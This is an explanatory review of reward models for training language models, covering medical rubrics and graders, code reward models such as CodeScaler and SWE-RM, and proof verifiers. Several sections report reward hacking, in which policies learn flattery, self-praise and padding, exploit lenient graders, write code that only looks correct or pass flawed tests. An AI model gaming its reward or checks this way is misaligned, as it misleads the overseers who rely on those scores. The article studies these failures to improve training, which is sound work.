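A rubric splits one hard judgement into several easier ones. A judge that cannot tell whether a long medical answer is good overall may still be able to check whether it recommends a particular dose. An expert, or a model working from an expert's answer, writes the criteria once, and a grader applies them to every answer the policy gives in training. If the criteria contain most of the necessary expertise, the grader may not need to be large.

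### From criteria to a reward

The grader, usually a language model, marks each weighted criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the met criteria's share of the total weight.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The task is to decide how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

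The table applies their seven criteria and weights to two invented answers. Answer A works through the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk of a larger dose, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
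| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Says that the blood values show severe acidosis | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Mentions the risks of overcorrection | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

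Answer B scores slightly higher than Answer A. Answer A shows the calculation but doesn't note the lower dose, so it meets only half of the fourth criterion. A lenient grader that counts the criterion as met would raise Answer A's reward to 2.7 / 5.3, or 0.51. This mistake would train the policy towards an answer that gives more than five times the recommended dose.

The grader can also read all the criteria together and give the answer one rating from 1 to 10. This method worked best overall for Gunjal and colleagues, but makes it harder to tell why an answer got its score.

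### Training results from Scale AI

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question. The team then trained a 7B Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

On HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the medical policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the same grader's ratings without a rubric. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the relative gain was up to 7%. Using the same few general criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and correct, worked less well than writing criteria for each question.

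A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on another 1,000.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
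| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and using the reference answer to write the rubric added 12. Model-written rubrics did as well as physician-written ones when the model had a reference answer.

Gunjal and colleagues also varied the grader. The table shows the score of the policy trained with each one.

| Grader | With rubric (%) | Without rubric (%) |
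|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 26.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 |

Without rubrics, the policy trained with the 32B grader scored 3.4 points higher than the one trained with the 7B grader, but with rubrics the 7B grader's policy was 0.5 points ahead. This change depends mostly on one weak result, the 22.0% that the 7B grader's policy scored without rubrics. Rubrics made almost no difference at 14B, and the range across all four graders shrank only from 3.4 to 2.9 points.

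A static test provides stronger evidence. The team took about 3,000 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and used a model to write a worse version of each. Rubrics helped judge models of every size pick the better version, and helped small ones most.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers. A policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would therefore have scored well on the test too. The GPQA result is less vulnerable to this problem because GPQA questions have a known correct option.

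### Checking HealthBench's grader against physicians

HealthBench uses a model, originally GPT-4.1, to grade answers, so OpenAI compared the model's verdicts with those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes and reanalyses the data, in which 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case.

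The measure of agreement was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. The F1 for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Averaging the two scores matters because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 reached 0.709, and agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

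*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, reports a slightly less favourable result from a smaller check with other graders. On 52 of the original cases, the graders scored 0.667–0.674, compared with 0.728 for physicians. Model graders therefore agree with physicians about as well as another physician would, or slightly less well, and agreement between physicians is a modest standard.

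Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remainder depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases might therefore reduce disagreement slightly, but a larger grader cannot remove it.

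The check also covers only 34 criteria, which HealthBench reuses across many conversations. The benchmark has about 48,000 criteria, most written for a single conversation, and a grader may be better or worse at applying those.

### A 1.7B probe against an 8B judge

Grading every criterion separately is expensive if the grader writes out each verdict. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. The model reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and writes nothing. The probe takes the list of numbers, h, that represents the last token in one of the model's layers and computes

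probability that the criterion is met = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged. For reinforcement learning, the team trained each probe on GPT-4o's verdicts for 500 science answers, which cost about $2.43.

They then trained a 4B Qwen3 policy on the science prompts from Scale AI, changing only the grader between runs. For each grader, the table shows its agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed test (macro F1) and the score GPT-4o gave the policy trained with it. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

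| Qwen3 grader | Agreement, written verdict | Agreement, probe | Policy trained with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The policy trained on the 8B model's written verdicts scored 0.594, compared with 0.643 for the policy trained with the 1.7B probe. The 8B model used 24.98 hours of judging time and the probe used 2.33. The whole training run was only about a fifth shorter with the probe, because judging ran in parallel and the other steps took just as long.

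The two graders differed in format and training as well as size, so these results do not show that a small judge is better than a large one. GPT-4o labelled the probe's training data and scored the final policies, while the 8B judge was not trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. Training the 8B judge on such verdicts raised its agreement on the fixed test only from 0.609 to 0.642, so labels alone do not explain the probe's advantage on that test. Xie and colleagues did not use the trained judge as a reward.

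The other probes make the result look less general. Only the 1.7B probe beat the 8B judge's written verdicts, and training with the 8B probe produced the worst policy, even though that probe had the highest static agreement. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many answers nearly the same high score, the problem of low reward variance that Razin and colleagues analysed.

Two checks that did not depend on GPT-4o's scores show that training with the probe helped. The policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, and members of the research team preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's in 72 of 100 comparisons. Neither check compared the probe-trained policy with one trained against the 8B judge.

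### Reward models trained for medicine

The probe learned from a larger general model, but a medical verifier can also learn from questions with known answers. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Med-TIV, an 8B model, to judge whether a chain of medical reasoning contains an error. It can search medical abstracts and textbooks before giving its verdict. Training rewarded the model when its verdict matched the label.

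The team tested Med-TIV by generating up to 32 answers to each question in MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. Med-TIV discarded the answers it judged wrong, and the most common remaining answer became the final one. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Policy | One answer | Majority vote | Majority vote after Med-TIV's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.96 | 66.38 | 75.26 |
| AlphaMed 7B (medical) | 71.01 | 74.23 | 75.65 |
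| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.21 | 75.26 | 75.96 |

With the 7B Qwen policy, Med-TIV reached 75.26%, compared with 69.99% and 64.89% for two earlier medical reward models. A 32B model also reached 75.26% with a plain majority vote. The filtered 7B policy's reported lead over it comes from a comparison that gave the larger model only one attempt. Filtering raised the majority-vote score by 8.9 points for the weakest policy but only 0.7 for the strongest.

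*MedPRMBench* (2026) also found small gains. Its medical reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, added 0.24 to 1.10 points to a majority vote over 64 answers, across three policies and two exams.

These tests compare ways of choosing an answer. They do not compare a medical verifier with a larger general judge, and they do not train a policy. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) does use a medical grader in reinforcement learning, an 8B model trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts to avoid paying for GPT-4.1 throughout the run. Saving money is a practical reason to specialise a small grader, but it does not show that the grader trained a better policy than GPT-4.1 would have. None of these cases shows a medical reward model beating a larger general judge, either on a static test or as a training signal.

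### How policies exploit a rubric

A policy can exploit a rubric it never sees, because it gradually learns from its rewards what the grader accepts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length among the tricks that policies learn.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's improvement came from such errors. This team, also at Scale AI, trained a 7B policy on medical and science prompts with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the grader. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel. Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the grader had newly begun to mark as met and calculated

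exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

If the policy gains credit for criteria with a total weight of 10, and every panel model rejects the credit for criteria with a total weight of 4, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because it excludes credits that only one or two panel models reject.

| Grader | Agreement with the panel, medicine / science | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
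|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% / 92.1% | 15–21%, no rise | 19–28%, no rise |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger grader, gpt-oss-120b, kept improving. Larger policies of 14B and 32B parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini at about the same rate as the 7B policy.

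Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The grader accepts an answer that meets only part of a criterion, as with the missing lower dose in the bicarbonate example.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The grader credits something that the answer never says. It might accept a low dose as an explanation of why the dose is low, or accept a claim without the supporting reason that the criterion requires.
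- **Loose matches (29.4%).** The grader accepts a related point, such as a general warning about side effects where the criterion asks for the risk of overcorrection.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportion in each group was nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would address many errors in the first group for graders of any size, though nobody tested this here.

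### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

A policy can also gain reward without fooling the grader if it meets every listed criterion but gets worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training with gpt-oss-120b. The panel chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but chose the original policy's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them.

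On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the avoidance criteria fell slightly.

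HealthBench has the same imbalance to a lesser degree, with 76% of the weight on presence. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) found that medical fine-tuning raised a 70B model's HealthBench score by 9.9 points, but by only 4.6 after adjustment for answer length. The model learned by imitation, so longer answers can raise the score even when a model hasn't been trained against the grader.

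The panel's overall ratings still fell with a stronger grader, but by less. The medical policy's rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. In science, the rating fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Human experts did not make these overall comparisons, so the size of the decline depends partly on the panel models' preferences.

### When a cheap grader is enough

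Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more favourable conclusion about inexpensive graders. They trained Qwen3 policies on HealthBench with 12 graders and scored the results with three frontier models. The table shows some of the graders, with agreement measured as F1 for "met" verdicts.

| Grader in training | Agreement with the frontier models | 8B policy | 1.7B policy |
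|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| No training | | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Training with Gemma 4 26B as the grader produced an 8B policy almost as good as the best one, though Gemma uses only about 4B parameters per token. Grading 1,000 answers with it cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because of the difference in price per token. A grader's agreement with the frontier models again predicted training results poorly. Qwen3 8B agreed with them as often as Gemma 4 26B did, but the policies trained with it collapsed, for reasons the team could not establish. When LFM2 24B was the grader, the 1.7B policy's answers shrank to about one token.

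Price and size are therefore poor guides to whether a grader is weak. Plesner and colleagues did not train with any of the three frontier models, so the results do not show that Gemma matches them as a training signal. They also did not repeat the runs in a controlled way, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

Their frontier models also graded with the rubrics, so this evaluation would miss a decline like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubrics. In Plesner and colleagues' finance and law runs, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every grader. The team did not test whether the extra text was useful.

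Developers who cannot afford a panel of frontier models can still look for the point where training stops helping. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of where the panel's score peaked, while GPT-4o-mini's reward did not indicate when to stop.

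Stopping training early leaves the rubric's defects in place. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix defective criteria before training starts. It also describes another method, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the policy never trains twice on the same rubric. Criteria that penalise mistakes are hard to write well. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written criteria about common pitfalls, the policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that a model writing a rubric cannot easily predict which mistakes a policy will make.

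## Specialised reward models for code

For code, running tests can often replace a learned grader. A program runs the policy's answer on a set of test inputs and gives a reward of 1 if every output is right. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) advises developers to rely on running the code whenever they have reliable tests. But many coding tasks have no usable tests, so several teams have trained reward models that judge code without running it.

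### Where tests fall short

Tests work best on short, self-contained programs, while most real code depends on other software. To test a change to a real project, a developer first has to rebuild the project's environment, usually in a container, an isolated system with the right software installed. According to Nvidia's team, the burden of running many containers had limited earlier training efforts to about 10,000 tasks. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, add that ordinary tests measure only whether code works. Their reward models, from 0.6B to 32B parameters, also score speed, memory use, readability and security, and they report that accuracy improves with size.

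Incomplete tests can reward wrong code. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a collection of machine-written problems. The task is to count certain flower arrangements for any n from 3 to 30, but the tests stop at n = 9. A brute-force program follows about 33,000 branches at n = 9 and passes, but at n = 30 it would follow more than 10^17 and run out of time.

A pass-or-fail reward also treats all failing attempts alike, so the policy learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Rewarding the share of tests passed can distinguish between them, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, found that it did not reliably improve the final policy. The extra learning signal did not consistently make fully correct programs more likely.

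A static check, which inspects a program's text without running it, is an alternative that takes less compute. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, found that using such a check as the reward improved three of four models and cut training time by up to half for some.

### How CodeScaler learns from tests

Zhu and colleagues built CodeScaler by training Skywork's general reward models further on code, at 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters. They first trained the policy Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 programming problems with verified tests, and kept its solutions from the last 150 of 250 training steps. They then paired solutions that passed every test with solutions that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 comparisons for the usual Bradley–Terry loss. CodeScaler's training data depends on tests, but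 the model doesn't need them to score an answer.

The team also added pairs in which the rejected code solved a different problem, and these made up about 30% of the data. Without them, a policy might earn a high score with good code that solves the wrong problem. On held-out examples, CodeScaler scored a correct solution above a bad one 99% of the time with the added pairs, up from 91% without them.

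Code that doesn't parse fails any test automatically, but a reward model may give it a high score if it looks plausible. A program therefore checks each answer before CodeScaler scores it. If the answer splits its code over several blocks, or the code has a syntax error, the reward is 0. Otherwise the reward is

reward = ln(1 + e^z)

where z is CodeScaler's raw score. The result is always above zero, so valid code always beats invalid code. A raw score of −3 becomes 0.05, and a raw score of 5 becomes 5.01. Without the formula, valid code with a raw score of −3 would rank below code that cannot run at all.

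### A 1.7B specialist against an 8B generalist

The table compares CodeScaler with Skywork's general 8B reward model, built on Qwen3, and with AceCodeRM, a 7B code reward model from 2025. The second column gives the average score of an 8B policy trained with each reward on four coding benchmarks. The third gives the average when the reward model picks the best of eight solutions.

| Source of reward | Trained policy | Best-of-8 | RM-Bench |
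|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0 | | |
| Running the tests | 37.0 | | |
| Skywork 8B (general) | 29.3 | 41.2 | 81.5 |
| AceCodeRM 7B | 33.2 | 40.5 | 72.2 |
| CodeScaler 1.7B | 35.4 | 38.2 | 78.8 |
| CodeScaler 4B | 37.2 | 39.8 | 82.9 |
| CodeScaler 8B | 38.6 | 44.2 | 84.1 |

The policy trained with the 1.7B CodeScaler model scored 6.1 points higher than the one trained with the general 8B model, although CodeScaler was worse at picking solutions and less accurate on RM-Bench. A developer who chose between them by either measure would have picked the worse reward model for training.

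Part of the 6.1-point gap comes from the handling of invalid code, which the Skywork run in the table lacked. When Zhu and colleagues added it, the Skywork-trained policy's average rose to about 32.0, still 3.4 points behind the 1.7B model.

The training data probably explains much of the rest. Reinforcement learning used the same starting policy and the same problems that had produced CodeScaler's training data, so that data included the mistakes this policy tends to make. This overlap would have helped less in the main best-of-8 comparison, where the solutions came from another model, ReasonFlux-Coder-7B. Specialising the 1.7B model also made little difference on RM-Bench, raising its accuracy on the code questions by only 0.8 points.

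Increasing the reward model's size from 1.7B to 8B still raised the trained policy's score by 3.2 points. At 8B, with the same handling of invalid code, replacing the Skywork model with CodeScaler raised it by about 6.6 points, so specialisation added roughly twice as much as a nearly fivefold increase in size. The best-of-8 figures are less certain, since the paper elsewhere gives CodeScaler 8B an average of 42.9 instead of 44.2.

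### Learned rewards compared with running tests

Training with CodeScaler 8B as the reward also produced better policies than training with tests, by 1.6 points for the 8B policy and 4.2 for a 14B one. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its finer scores, which can rank one failing program above another. The comparison slightly favours CodeScaler, because it had already been trained on test results for these problems, taken from the later part of an earlier training run. On two collections of machine-written problems it had not been trained on, its lead over tests was 0.6 to 2.2 points.

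Training with a reward model can also use problems that have no tests. Adding 20,000 of these to the original 24,000 raised the 8B policy's average from 38.6 to 39.6, a small gain for nearly twice as many problems. The training run with the Skywork model collapsed on the larger set as answers grew very long.

The reward model depends on the quality of the tests used to label its training data. The team trained another version of CodeScaler on attempts labelled by weaker, machine-written tests, then used both versions to train policies on a third collection. On Codeforces contest problems, the policy trained with the weaker version scored 11.6, compared with 16.0 for the standard version and 13.2 for that collection's own tests. A reward model trained on bad tests can therefore do worse than imperfect tests used directly.

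### Judging whole software tasks

CodeScaler scores single programs, but a software agent explores a project, edits files and runs commands, often over dozens of steps, before submitting a patch (a set of changes to the code). In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to read the whole record of such an attempt and answer whether the attempt solved the task. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes". SWE-RM has 30B total and 3B active parameters, and learned from about 100,000 attempts labelled by tests.

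More training data improved both selection and calibration. Reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could get worse at selection as the number of candidates grew, because a single badly overrated attempt can be chosen over better ones. Selection improved up to about 25,000 training attempts and then levelled off, but calibration kept improving. In a well-calibrated model, for example, 70% of the attempts scored at 0.7 succeed. The average calibration error fell from 0.48 with 500 training examples to about 0.07 with 100,000.

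Calibration may matter more for training than for selecting the best attempt. Two early versions raised the success rate by almost the same amount when used for selection, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they were used as rewards in training, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The failed version had three times the calibration error, but it was also worse at telling successes from failures in general, so the experiment does not show which weakness caused the collapse.

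Shum and colleagues then combined SWE-RM with tests. An attempt that passed received 1 plus its SWE-RM score, and a finished attempt that failed received only the score. The policy trained on this combined reward solved 54.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, compared with 51.8% when it trained on tests alone. Training on SWE-RM alone gave faster early progress but a weaker final result. On four other benchmarks, it did about as well as training on tests.

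The paper does not compare SWE-RM at different sizes, but it shows that size cannot make up for poor training. An earlier 32B verifier, trained on 2,636 attempts, picked a successful attempt for 51.2% of tasks, compared with 62.0% for SWE-RM.

To train its Nemotron-Cascade models, Nvidia's team used a much larger judge, the existing coding model Kimi-Dev-72B, without training it for the job. The team asked it whether the policy's patch did the same thing as the human-written one, and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. For comparison, the team also trained a policy using the textual similarity between the two patches as the reward. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that a 14B policy solved.

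| Reward | Given the right files | Given files found automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Textual similarity | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Textual similarity, scores below 0.5 set to zero | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| 72B judge | 43.0 | 42.3 |

The 72B judge beat the better text comparison by only 0.2 and 0.7 points. Ignoring low scores helped the text comparison but not the judge, which suggests that even the judge's low scores carried some information. Nvidia's comparison included neither a smaller judge nor real tests, so it provides little evidence about the value of 72B parameters.

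Comparing a patch with a reference can mislead, because a correct fix can look quite different from the reference. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a 9B verifier that can search the project. The verifier writes two to four questions about the fix, such as where it should take effect, and runs copies of itself to search the code for answers. In one case, an earlier verifier gave a correct patch with an unusual form a score of 0.04, while Dockerless gave it 0.996.

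The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by a 9B policy after reinforcement learning with different rewards.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| Earlier verifier (DeepSWE) | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Running the tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

Dockerless worked almost as well as tests as a reward, but even tests added at most 3.6 points, which leaves little room for rewards to differ. Scoring took only 7.2% of the time spent on each attempt. Dockerless also told good patches from bad ones better than GPT-5.4, which had no special training. Its AUC, the chance that a successful attempt outscores a failed one, was 81.0%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5.4. Without searching, its AUC was still 78.3%, so searching accounted for about half of its lead. The other half probably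 came from its training on patches labelled by tests. Dockerless removes the need for tests, but it still needs a human-written patch for every task.

### Unfamiliar languages, projects and longer tasks

CodeScaler was trained on Python solutions, but it also improved selection in four other languages. Choosing among eight candidates, it raised accuracy from 26.8% to 34.8% in Java and from 21.4% to 25.0% in Go. The general Skywork model did nearly as well, with 32.9% and 24.4%, and the two tied in JavaScript. CodeScaler kept its general ability, but its advantage over Skywork mostly did not carry over to these languages. Nobody has reported using it to train a policy in them.

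Results on whole projects are less encouraging. Dockerless's AUC fell from 81.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses Python projects, to 72.1% on a multilingual set, even though its training data included other languages. GPT-5.4 fell further, to 59.5%.

Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, trained a 30B judge on attempts from three collections of software tasks. Its overall accuracy rose from 57% to 78%, but always answering "success" would score about 66%, because that share of the test attempts succeeded. On R2E-Gym, the collection with the least data, the trained judge scored 62%, while always answering "success" would score 68%. The test issues were new, but the team did not separate the data by project, so accuracy could be lower on entirely new projects.

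Attempts at longer tasks can exceed a judge's context limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of attempts. At 256,000 tokens it could score all of them, and the attempts it picked succeeded 74.4% of the time instead of 67.4%. But Hu and Chong cite a newer benchmark, LoLBench, on which attempts average millions of tokens. Their own work excluded every attempt longer than 64,000 tokens.

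### Code that only looks right

A judge that does not run code has to rely on how the code looks, and CodeScaler's mistakes show what a policy could exploit. When its top-scoring solution was wrong, the code was 28% longer and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords than when it was right. One task was to move black balls to the right in as few swaps as possible. CodeScaler gave 4.0 to a correct 278-character solution and 7.5 to a 661-character one that moved the balls to the left.

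Zhu and colleagues looked for reward hacking by extending one training run from 250 to 650 steps. CodeScaler's scores and the policy's real success rate rose together throughout. This is good evidence that an 8B policy doesn't hack CodeScaler on familiar problems, but a stronger policy might find flaws that this one did not.

SWE-RM and SWE-Critix, which judge whole attempts, read the agent's own messages along with its code, so a policy could also learn to describe its work more convincingly instead of doing it better. Neither team reports a test for this. SWE-Critix identified only 64% of failed attempts as failures, so more than a third would have received the reward for success.

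Tests also have exploitable gaps, and a judge that doesn't run code is a poor way to close them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes an attempt to block wrong but passing patches by adding tests. A language model judged whether each new test worked. In 61 cases where the model approved a test, its verdict could be checked by running the code, and it was wrong in 30 of them. Only one of the seven flawed tasks it declared repaired had actually been repaired.

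Some recent systems therefore run the tests and use a model to judge what the tests miss. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a judge inspected each patch that passed and gave zero reward to any that had cheated. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the policy's own comparisons to rank attempts but keeps every passing attempt above every failing one, so fooling the judge cannot lift a failing attempt above a passing one. This rule requires tests, so it offers no protection on tasks without them, where developers most need a learned reward.

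## A frontier-size verifier for mathematical proofs

A proof written in ordinary language cannot be checked by running it, as code can. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade such proofs and used its grades as the reward for training a model that writes them. The verifier is large as well as specialised. The team trained it from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base, and Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek Math V2 Guide* (2025) gives the finished model's size as 685B parameters. The proof writer is the same size because the team started it from the verifier's weights in each round of training.

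### Why a correct answer is not enough

When a problem has a numerical answer, developers usually reward the policy for matching it. Many proof problems have no answer to match, because the problem already states the conclusion. Even when there is an answer, faulty reasoning can reach it. For example, a policy asked to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms could cross out the two sixes and get 1/4, which is correct, so the solution would earn full marks if only the final answer were rewarded.

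In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions in which a 7B model had reached the right answer. A substantial share of these solutions contained wrong steps, and the share was larger for harder problems.

Rewarding final answers doesn't teach a model to check proofs. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, trained a 4B model this way and raised its success on validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5%. The share of proofs in which it labelled every step correctly barely changed, from 48.2% to 48.3%.

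### Learning from expert grades

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems and had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians graded a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists any faults and then gives one of the three grades. The team trained it by reinforcement learning with this reward:

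reward = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|

R_format is 1 if the response contains an evaluation and a grade in the required form, and 0 otherwise. If the expert graded a proof 0.5 and the verifier grades it 1, the reward is 0.5.

### Checking the verifier's criticisms

This reward depends on the grade but not on the faults. A verifier can therefore earn full reward for a low grade that it justifies with a fault that does not exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it names are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its grade does not fit the faults. The verifier's reward became

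reward = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Suppose the task is to prove that the square of every odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. A proof checks the squares 1, 9, 25 and 49, then concludes that the result holds for all odd numbers. An expert gives it 0, because four examples do not establish a general rule. The table shows the reward for four possible analyses of this proof, all in the required form.

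| Verifier's analysis | Grade | R_score | R_meta | Reward without second check | Reward with second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "49 leaves a remainder of 2" (false) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The false claim and the real gap | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the real gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No fault found | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the grade is right but the fault is invented (49 is 6 × 8 + 1), so the second check cuts the reward from 1 to 0. In the last row, the second check gives full marks to an analysis that missed the gap, because it assesses only the faults listed in an analysis. Missed faults lower the reward only through R_score.

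With the second check in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed as accurate as before. The quality scores came from the meta-verifier, which also supplied part of the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence. It collected 888 machine-written proofs that mathematicians had analysed in detail. A separate model then compared each verifier's reasons with the experts'. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave acceptable reasons for only 55.1%.

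The team also trained a 35B verifier in two ways and tested both versions on 94 other proofs, scoring each by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid and on invalid proofs. The version rewarded only for its verdicts scored 66.4, and the version also rewarded for its reasons scored 69.0. The test is small, but it suggests that better reasons can also lead to better verdicts.

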